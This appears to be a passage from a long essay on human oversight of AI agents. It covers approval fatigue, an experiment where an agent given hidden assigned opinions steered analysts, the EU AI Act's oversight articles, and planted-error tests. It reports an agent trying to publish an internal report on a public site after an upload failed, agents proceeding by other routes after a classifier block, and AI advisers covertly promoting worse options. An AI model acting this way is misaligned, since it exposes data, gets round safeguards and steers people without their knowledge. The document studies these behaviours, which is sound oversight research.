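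This helps reconcile the two sets of data. Developers who approve 97% of commands and reject 39% of plans may be like Nguyen's climber, who stops thinking about the rope in order to think about the route. If so, more prompts about individual commands would require developers to focus on what they have learned to ignore. Designers would do better to ask them about plans and direction, and to leave most commands to an automated check, which isn't subject to fatigue.

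A developer who saw only the commands that the classifier had blocked would also have much better reason to read them. Under the earlier assumptions, 69 in 100 of them would be dangerous, instead of 1 in 100. Developers who weigh the odds and developers who act from habit should both pay more attention to requests that are rare and usually dangerous. In practice, Claude Code often finds another way to proceed after a block without asking anyone, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

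Reviewing plans also has a limit, because agents can depart from the plan. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Reviewing a plan to upload the report to the internal drive would not have given a developer the chance to object to the public site.

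## Analysts whose agent had been assigned an opinion

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to save their attention for plans and direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to analyze about 400,000 sessions. The model attributed about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, to users, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. But a transcript can't show what a user would have planned if the agent had suggested something else. To find out, researchers have to vary the agent's opinion and see whether people's choices change.

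*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which analysts worked with an agent that had been assigned an opinion. According to Anthropic's companion post, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the trial tested the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

### Five decisions and five coin flips

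The participants were 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. Each acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an optional, subsidised advice service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site.

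The work took about an hour with Claude Code and involved five decisions, which the data scientist Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms |
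| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

Competent analysts use both levels adjustment and difference-in-differences. Levels adjustment compares farms that joined the service with farms that didn't, after allowing for known differences between them. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over time, and assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the service.

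For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. According to KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), no participant guessed that the agent had such instructions.

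An invented example shows how much the choice of weighting can matter. Suppose a fifth of the farms are large and grow 80% of the crop, and the service raises their yields by 1%. The other farms are small, and it raises theirs by 6%. The average gain can correctly be calculated as 2% if farms are weighted by production, in which case the board should end the service, or as 5% if every farm counts equally, in which case the board should extend it.

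### What the coin flips changed

Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Because a coin flip set the agent's opinion, the trial can separate the agent's influence from coincidental agreement, which approval counts can't do. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently. The other 28% did not depend on the agent's opinion, and half of those matched it by chance.

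Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had registered four estimates in their analysis plan. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the agent's opinion made no difference:

| Effect of the agent's opinion on | Percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Switching after having taken a side | 53 | below 0.001 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
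| The final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |

Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, which implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation is smaller and could be due to chance. Each person made only one recommendation, so the trial had a quarter as much data on this as on the analytical decisions. But the agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, as the weighting example shows. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's opinions on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. With 50 people, the difference is only about ten recommendations, so the indirect effect is plausible but its size is uncertain.

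KIberblick points out that the researchers registered the plan after the first 17 participants had started. They therefore had some room to choose an analysis that suited the early results, but hardly enough to produce a 72-point difference between groups assigned by coin flip.

IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how much the agent influenced people. The trial could easily have missed a moderate difference, because it had only 50 participants and most of them followed the agent most of the time. Still, if a general attitude of trust had driven the result, sceptics would probably have differed from the others, as they did when people checked greenhouse-gas figures in *Bias in the Loop*.

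Expertise did help in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), where 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less of the test, but more often broke the task down and examined the agent's output. That test contained mistakes for an expert to find, whereas the agent at Greenfields recommended methods that an expert would recognise as sound.

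The agent also seems to have been useful. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. Analysts were not randomly assigned to work with or without the agent, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort. All three researchers were at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the randomised results and, unlike them, it favours the company's product.

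The trial used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and just under a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. An ordinary agent isn't told to take sides, so it may argue less insistently, but it does have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned opinion, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

### No accuracy to match

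Calibrated reliance usually depends on how often a system is right, which is no guide when both options are defensible. Herdağdelen and colleagues make this point about over-reliance research in general, where researchers assume that each question has a correct answer. Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark doesn't help either. If both options earn the same payoff, the ideal decision-maker gains nothing by judging case by case, and the formulas for reliance loss and discrimination loss become zero divided by zero.

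The four analytical decisions lack a correct answer for different reasons. Whether the two groups of farms would have changed alike without the service is a factual question, but the analyst can't observe the answer. How to weight the farms depends on what the cooperative wants. A board that cares about the total harvest should weight by production, and one that cares about the typical member should count farms equally. An analyst could therefore judge a weighting by whether it suits the board's purpose, and could ask the board what that purpose is.

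The analyst's own opinion before hearing from the agent is hard to use as another standard, because many participants probably had no opinion yet, and experts' opinions change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, object to treating scientists' ratings of research ideas as a gold standard for this reason. Similarly, an analyst who changes her mind after talking to an agent might have changed it anyway.

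Consistency between an analyst's estimate and recommendation is a better test. If the board asked for a gain of at least 3%, an analyst who estimates 2% and still recommends extending the service needs to explain why, whatever one thinks of the method. The agent's opinion may have made such conflicts more common by 23 points, but this is one of the trial's two uncertain estimates.

Some of the harm appears only when many people use the same agent. Suppose 100 teams study the same data and, left alone, would split evenly over the weighting. If their agents all favour the same option and the teams follow them as often as the trial's participants did, 86 will choose it. Anyone comparing the results will see near-agreement and may conclude that the question is settled. No team has made a mistake, so checking each team's work would not reveal the problem.

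### Persuasion, effort and unnoticed deference

When participants had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

Persuasion could explain much of this. The agent argued honestly for respectable options, and people who find an argument convincing tend to repeat it, with no special reason to say where they heard it. A doctor explaining a prescription describes what the drug does without mentioning the lecturer who taught her about it.

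But participants mostly heard only one side of the case, and that side had been chosen at random. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39% of decisions the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. One-sided advice can persuade people even when it favors a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. One of the four options was designed to be the best, and some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse one. Those advisers raised the odds that people preferred the worse option roughly five to eight times, and most people still called them helpful.

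Participants may instead have been saving effort, as a calculating overseer would if she thought the options about equally good. She would gain nothing by deliberating between them, and disagreeing with the agent that writes the code takes more work than agreeing. But equally defensible options can have very different consequences, so an analyst who realised that the weighting might decide the fate of the service should have given it more thought than most of the coding. However, Greenfields doesn't exist, so a participant who considered only her own interests had little reason to bother.

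The most worrying possibility is that people deferred without noticing, which does happen to experts. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. The prices influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted the influence and the estate agents largely denied it.

The evidence that this happened at Greenfields is weaker than it looks from the figures. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. The ownership question was about the final recommendation, on which the agent's direct influence was small and uncertain, so some participants who called the recommendation their own may have been right. Those who didn't mention the agent in a justification may still have been aware of its influence.

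In about three-quarters of all decisions, the agent stated its opinion before the participant had taken a position. Accepting a reasonable suggestion is then the easiest thing to do, which probably explains many of these decisions. Doing so also resembles Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, since many participants never asked whether there was an alternative. Persuasion is a better explanation when participants gave up a position they had already taken, although some may just have wanted to move on with the task.

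A further trial could separate these explanations. In one group the agent would only state a preference, and in another it would only give the arguments for it. If persuasion is the main cause, the arguments alone should produce most of the effect. The researchers could also ask each analyst how many of the four decisions would have gone the other way if the agent had argued the opposite. The true average in the original trial was about 2.9. If analysts' answers averaged one, they would have missed most of the agent's influence.

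### Choosing who should decide

The philosophers Kevin Dorst, Ben Levinstein, Bernhard Salow and colleagues have studied when deference is reasonable. In their account, you defer to someone on a question if you would rather base your decisions on their probabilities than on your own, while keeping your own values. If a walker defers to a weather app about rain, she uses its forecast to decide what to pack, but she still judges for herself how bad it would be to get wet. They prove that, at least when the number of possibilities is finite, preferring someone's probabilities for every decision on a question is equivalent to expecting their estimates to be at least as accurate as yours.

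This definition also covers experts who doubt themselves. Older theories required you to adopt an expert's probabilities exactly, which leads to a contradiction if the expert isn't certain of being the expert. Dorst and colleagues require only that your estimate be above some level when you learn that the expert's is. An agent could therefore be worth deferring to even if it admits that a good analyst might disagree with it.

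A calculating overseer can defer in this sense by judging the source once instead of each case. The participants had some grounds to defer on technical matters, because the agent seemed to write sound code. But under the definition, the person who defers still decides questions of value. An analyst who let the agent choose the weighting also let it decide whose gains counted, which the agent's accuracy could not justify, however high it was.

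Philosophers also disagree about what should happen to your own reasons once you have recognised an authority. Linda Zagzebski argued that the authority's belief should replace them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) calls this view AI Preemptionism when the authority is an AI system, and argues instead that the user should weigh the system's output as one reason alongside her own.

The case for replacement is stronger than it may sound. Suppose a system is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a clerk on 70%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right about 79% of the time. Unless the clerk can tell when the system is wrong, she lowers her expected score each time she overrules it.

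Her opinion is still useful because when she and the system agree, the system is right 95% of the time. In the original invoice example, approving on sight was worthwhile only above 90%. The clerk should therefore approve when she agrees with the system and open the invoice when she doesn't. If she ignored her own opinion, she would put the system's accuracy at 90% every time and have no way of knowing which invoices to open.

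Another objection to replacement, from Jennifer Lackey, is that people who have set aside their own reasons have no basis for rejecting an outrageous claim from an authority. Defenders can reply that such a claim is evidence against the authority's standing, but people need some independent knowledge to recognise it as outrageous. *Epistemic Deference to AI* adds that users must keep assessing a system's reliability, and that knowledge can't progress unless people keep their own grounds for belief.

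Analysts have a harder time weighing the agent's output when they have not yet formed reasons of their own. That is an argument for agents that ask for the user's view first. It also affects what a reader can infer from an expert's signature on a recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that such signatures are becoming weaker evidence of independent judgement.

Turner wants to be able to explain, before signing an analysis, why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. An agent makes the second part easy. The Greenfields analysis involves four choices with two options each, and an agent could run all 16 versions. If they all led to the same recommendation, it would hardly matter who had made the choices. If the recommendation depended on the weighting, the analyst could take the choice of weighting to the board.

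## The overseer described in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. If the overseers defer as readily as the analysts at Greenfields did, the requirement will protect people less than it appears to.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The clerk's invoice program would probably not count as high-risk, but a program that ranks job applicants would. A software company might provide the ranking program, and an employer might deploy it.

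### What the overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output
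- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar

The provider must make these abilities possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". It can write a clear manual and build a stop button, but it can't make the overseer pay attention.

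The power to override is also unconditional. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) records that, while the Act was still a draft, the European Parliament proposed that overseers should not interfere if doing so would increase risks or harm performance. The final article has no such limit. In the off-switch game, a robot does better without a human who blocks too many good actions. The Act leaves overseers to judge when stepping in will help.

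### Two people for one match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The reason given in Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences.

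Laux suggests that the rule may be a safeguard against overseers with bad incentives. If lawmakers wanted better judgements, he argues, they should have added a third person, because two are almost always too few to gain from pooling opinions. That is a good objection to a majority vote, but here each person has a veto. Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones:

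| Who decides | False matches confirmed | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 10% |
| Two people who judge independently and must both confirm | 4% | 19% |
| Two people, the second of whom copies the first | 20% | 10% |
| A majority of three who judge independently | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Two people who judge a match independently, either of whom can veto it, protect best against false matches, though they also reject more true ones. The benefit disappears if one copies the other, and it shrinks if both defer to the system that proposed the match. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

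The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas can lead to someone's arrest or deportation.

### The deployer's duties and when they begin

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must generally tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions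 about them.

Article 26 covers the system's performance in more detail than the overseer's. The "support" it requires for overseers could include enough time for each case, but it sets no maximum caseload. It also doesn't explicitly require deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. As of December 2026, the dates are:

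| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, including copies sold later. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 could still sell it to private employers in 2031 without meeting Article 14, provided it doesn't significantly change the design.

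The same regulation weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent.

### The kind of person the law needs

According to Recital 73, high-risk systems should, where appropriate, guide and inform overseers so that they can decide "if, when and how to intervene". An overseer who decides this way resembles Coleman's calculating truster. She can use what she knows about the system's limitations to estimate p, the chance that the system is right, and her power to override it lets her act on that estimate.

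But Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so the losses from a mistake often fall on someone other than the overseer. Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a loan, with a 10% chance of being wrong. A wrongful refusal would cost the applicant €500 but cause the loan officer only €5 worth of trouble. Checking the file takes €20 worth of her time, and on average it saves the applicant €50 and the officer 50 cents. She will approve the refusal without checking unless she counts the applicant's loss as well as her own costs.

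The law therefore depends on a conscientious official. She may weigh what is at stake for the applicant, or she may simply believe that a decent loan officer reads the file. Article 14 doesn't specify how she should decide, and either approach would work if she reads carefully enough.

Institutional trust could undermine this arrangement. Before selling a system, a provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, sometimes with an outside auditor. An overseer may reasonably take that assessment as evidence that the system is sound. Yet oversight under Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. If she stops looking because of the assessment, she will miss those risks.

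### Whether awareness reduces automation bias

The drafters of Article 14 evidently knew that overseers might defer too much. Their specific remedy is to make overseers aware of this tendency, but the evidence that this works is poor. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Laux also reports doubts that extra training can close the gap between people and the systems they oversee.

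Awareness is also a weak remedy for habituation, because knowing that attention fades may not stop it from fading. People with the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes can accept a general warning without applying it to the case in front of them. Those who defer without noticing, like the estate agents, may think the warning is about other people.

A general warning can also make oversight worse. An overseer who can't tell good advice from bad, like the random reviewer in the earlier example, does worse if the warning makes them more sceptical of a system that is usually right. Laux cites research showing that people sometimes prefer human predictions even when an algorithm is more accurate. Article 14 mentions relying too much on AI but not relying on it too little.

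Specific information is more promising. A recruiter who learns that a system often misreads foreign diplomas knows which applications to open. The duty to help overseers understand a system's limitations covers this kind of information, and is probably more useful than the separate provision on automation bias.

### Professionals advised by a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment under conditions similar in some ways to those Article 14 describes. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports how 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for jobs or loans.

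The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks. In one, they solved as many sums as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants, with information that included their age, gender, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and chose one applicant from each pair. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, or how much that person had returned. Their choices also affected what applicants earned.

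The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 people had no AI advice.
- 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. They also showed both AI groups how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and everyone was free to ignore the advice. So the warned participants had been told about an important limitation, had help interpreting the output and could override it.

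The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed this bias, while the generic AI reversed it, so that they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

But neither AI had much influence on individual choices. Even when one applicant's grade was well above the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. A small influence could still reverse the overall gender bias, presumably because it pushed many choices in the same direction.

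The participants therefore fit neither description of an overseer. Calculating overseers who cared only about their pay and knew how well the AI predicted performance would have followed both systems almost every time. Conscientious officials who wanted to avoid discrimination would have relied less on the generic system than on the fair one.

The experiment is a limited test of awareness. The warning covered the system's bias but not the participants' own tendency to defer. Everyone who used the generic AI received the warning, so we don't know whether they would have followed the AI more without it. Participants may also have had too little information to calculate well. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals complained that they got no feedback on whether they or the AI had done well.

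The interviews also complicate the idea of a conscientious official, because the professionals were conscientious towards their employer rather than the applicant. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They saw their role as representing it and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The European Commission (2025), in its summary of the study, accepts that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

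### False security and accountability

Ben Green makes a broader argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The policies ask people to perform oversight that studies suggest people cannot perform, and they lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms by promising a safeguard. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for harm, while the low-level staff who operate the system take the blame.

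A safeguard could make matters worse if officials overestimate how well it works. Suppose caseworkers get 10% of decisions wrong by themselves, and a new AI system gets 20% wrong. An agency would normally reject the system. But if officials believe that overseers will catch 90% of its errors, they expect a final error rate of 2% and adopt it. If the overseers actually catch 14%, about what the coding testers managed, the final rate is about 17%, which is lower than the system's 20% but higher than the caseworkers' original 10%.

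Green's claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. The Allegheny County staff overrode mistaken labels more often than correct ones, and Laux points out that nobody can yet say in general how reliable overseers are. But the point about legitimacy holds even if overseers are useful, as long as they catch fewer errors than officials expect. Officials may well be too optimistic, since *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the emerging default safeguard for government AI in the United States too.

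Accountability is also an argument for keeping a human overseer, regardless of how many errors they catch. *Better Together?*, a 2025 legal article on the AI Act with the same title as the Colorado child-welfare study, gives it as one of the reasons for assigning oversight to people. An AI system can't answer to a court or a rejected applicant, but a named official can explain a decision, reverse it and face consequences for making it carelessly.

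This is a good reason to have someone in charge, but it doesn't show that the person should be whoever clicks "approve". Blaming a loan officer who had 30 seconds per case and no access to the file is unfair. Blaming her could also make oversight worse, because it would give her the same reason the child-welfare supervisor had to agree with the system against her own judgement. Responsibility should therefore extend to the managers who decide how much time overseers get and to the developers who set the system's thresholds.

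### Building distrust into the institution

Green proposes that government agencies be required to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that any human oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it. Laux takes up the idea of making institutions responsible for effective oversight, and draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Sztompka argued that people can trust democracies partly because elections, courts and the separation of powers are designed on the assumption that officials may fail. This resembles Luhmann's point that people trust a system by relying on its internal controls.

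Laux calls his approach "institutionalised distrust". It applies to people who take part in a decision, such as a recruiter using AI advice, and to those who review it later, such as auditors. Either may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux proposes six principles, mainly for the public sector. The last column below covers what happens if overseers act from habit or deference, a problem he does not address separately.

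| Principle | What it involves | Would it survive habit or deference? |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Showing that the AI and its oversight work, preferably through experiments | Yes, if the tests resemble ordinary work |
| Periodical mandates | Rotating auditors so that they don't become too close to the companies they audit | Partly: newcomers have fewer habits but may defer more |
| Collective decisions | Having several people decide | Only if they judge independently |
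| Limited competence of institutions | Dividing powers so that oversight bodies check one another | Only if each body does its own checking |
| Justiciability and accountability | Allowing appeals and legal claims | Largely, if people know they have a reason to appeal |
| Transparency | Publishing how oversight works and how well it performs | Yes, if the published results include missed errors |

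Laux predicts, without experimental evidence, that the principles will improve incentives, but is less certain that they will improve competence. Rotation, for example, may remove auditors just as they become good at the job.

Appeals have an advantage over routine checks because a rejected applicant looks at the decision afresh and has a strong reason to find a mistake. But she may not know that the system favoured men, even if the employer tells her it used AI. And people who benefit from an error, such as a borrower who receives a loan by mistake, are unlikely to report it.

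Testing overseers is the most robust of these safeguards, because it can reveal missed errors whatever caused them. An employer could plant applications with AI recommendations it knows are wrong, count how many its recruiters catch, and change the process if they catch too few. This would work even if the recruiters did not recognise their own habits.

Laux thought that reading a requirement for such tests into the draft Act would go too far. The final Article 14 does not mention them either, although a regulator could argue that "effectively" implies some evidence of results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods, from simple checklists to expensive studies of how well oversight works. A checklist could confirm that overseers see each recommendation and have a button to reject it. But the coding testers had the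 equivalent of both, and most still approved the dangerous command.

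## Designs tested on overseers, from test images to forced pauses

Airports have for many years tested the security officers who check X-ray images of luggage. A computer sometimes adds a gun to an image, and the airport records whether the officer stops the bag. The job is a lot like approving an AI agent's commands, since almost every bag is harmless and one miss could be a disaster.

### Why people miss rare threats

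In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect, and it seems to grow as targets become even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

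*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects before giving up and need stronger evidence before they report a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that some people get used to answering "nothing there" and respond too quickly. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

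A calculating screener would do some of this. Suppose she asks how many times likelier a bag is to look the way it does if it contains a weapon than if it doesn't. If π is the share of bags that contain one, she should stop the bag when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a needless search / cost of a missed weapon)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half the bags contain a weapon and 99 when one in 100 does, so she should let a larger share of weapons through when they are rare. But if missing a weapon is 99 times as bad as a needless search, the threshold for rare weapons is 1 again, and she should be as suspicious as if half the bags contained one.

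People do take such stakes into account, but perhaps not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned a larger reward. When reward and frequency conflicted, though, frequency had more influence. (The rewards may have been too small to make up for the rarity, in which case a calculator would have done the same.)

People also learn from experience how rare targets are. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which the effect appeared for road hazards only when people received feedback on their answers. Developers get similar feedback all day, because nearly every command they approve runs without causing harm.

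### Test images in luggage

Most attempts to remove the prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including filming people as they searched, showing them which areas they hadn't looked at and making them wait before answering. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was interrupting the work with short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also increased false alarms.

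Threat image projection, a similar method that many countries require at airports, adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots the weapon, a message explains that it was a test. Airports use the results to identify weak screeners, and those who fall below a monthly standard may have to retrain.

Becker and colleagues tested whether scattered test images also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 test images, each with a T and followed by feedback, raised the share of all images containing a T to 25%. With the test images added, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, without more false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 people, test images raised the detection rate for ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6%.

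However, the benefit was limited to the kind of target used in the tests. When people had to look for either a T or an O and every test picture contained a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at items resembling the usual test target but didn't inspect more items, which may explain the difference. A clerk who regularly receives planted invoices with wrong totals might likewise become good at checking totals but no better at noticing a changed bank account. This is a serious limit for AI oversight, because testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

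Planted tests have other limits. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases were no better at improving detection than having two people check each scan.

### Planted errors for overseers of AI

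Anthropic's study of paid coding testers was a planted test of this kind, but each person saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether regular tests would keep people alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors in agents' output, and the evidence it cites for this kind of testing comes from airport screening.

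Tests that only measure overseers take much less of their time than tests that keep them alert. Suppose a clerk handles 1,000 invoices, of which ten are wrong. To keep the clerk alert by making one invoice in ten wrong, the firm would have to plant 100 errors, which would take the clerk 1,000 minutes to open. Planting 20 might be enough to measure what share of errors the clerk catches. The margin of error would be up to about 22 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank clerks but narrow enough to distinguish one who catches nine in ten from one who catches one in seven.

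Planted errors address habitual trust most directly, by making errors common enough that people keep looking. Becker and colleagues' last experiment suggested that test pictures help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. However, clerks who think the planted errors are real may conclude that the AI is worse than it is and reject good advice. If they know that some errors are harmless tests, a clerk who acts on incentives has no reason to look harder unless missing a test has consequences.

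Those consequences might have to be severe. The loan officer in the earlier example spends €20 worth of time on each check and gains 50 cents from it on average. If 2% of the refusals she sees were planted errors, the penalty for missing one would have to be about €975 to make checking every file worthwhile. Such a penalty would also encourage her to learn what the tests look like. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of oversight can become targets, and that employers can use the same data for surveillance.

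### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to add steps, called cognitive forcing functions, that interrupt a quick decision and prompt people to think before they accept an AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs in which people had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less. A vendor that judges its product by user satisfaction has a reason to remove them.

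Forced pauses seem aimed at the habit of approving without reading, but they could also influence an overseer who weighs whether reading is worth the time. If reading a command takes ten seconds and the approve button doesn't work for ten seconds, reading takes no extra time. This advantage disappears if the overseer can answer email in the meantime. Ten-second pauses on 200 prompts a day also add up to 33 minutes.

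Forced delays failed in visual search, which is a reason not to rely on them too much. A pause gives an overseer time to reconsider, but it doesn't make them look in the right place. It will probably help most when the overseer could recognise the mistake after a moment's thought.

Evidence is mixed on asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment, this brought the rate at which people accepted advice closer to the right level, but made them slightly worse at choosing which advice to accept. The step could also become routine, because someone who is going to accept the AI's answer anyway can type anything in the box. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments, but if the same question appears every time, people can prepare one answer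 and paste it in.

### Adapting the assistant to the user's trust

Using an intervention only when it seems necessary can keep it from becoming routine. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested assistants that change their behaviour according to how much the user currently trusts them. Lay people answered two-option science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice and learned whether each answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

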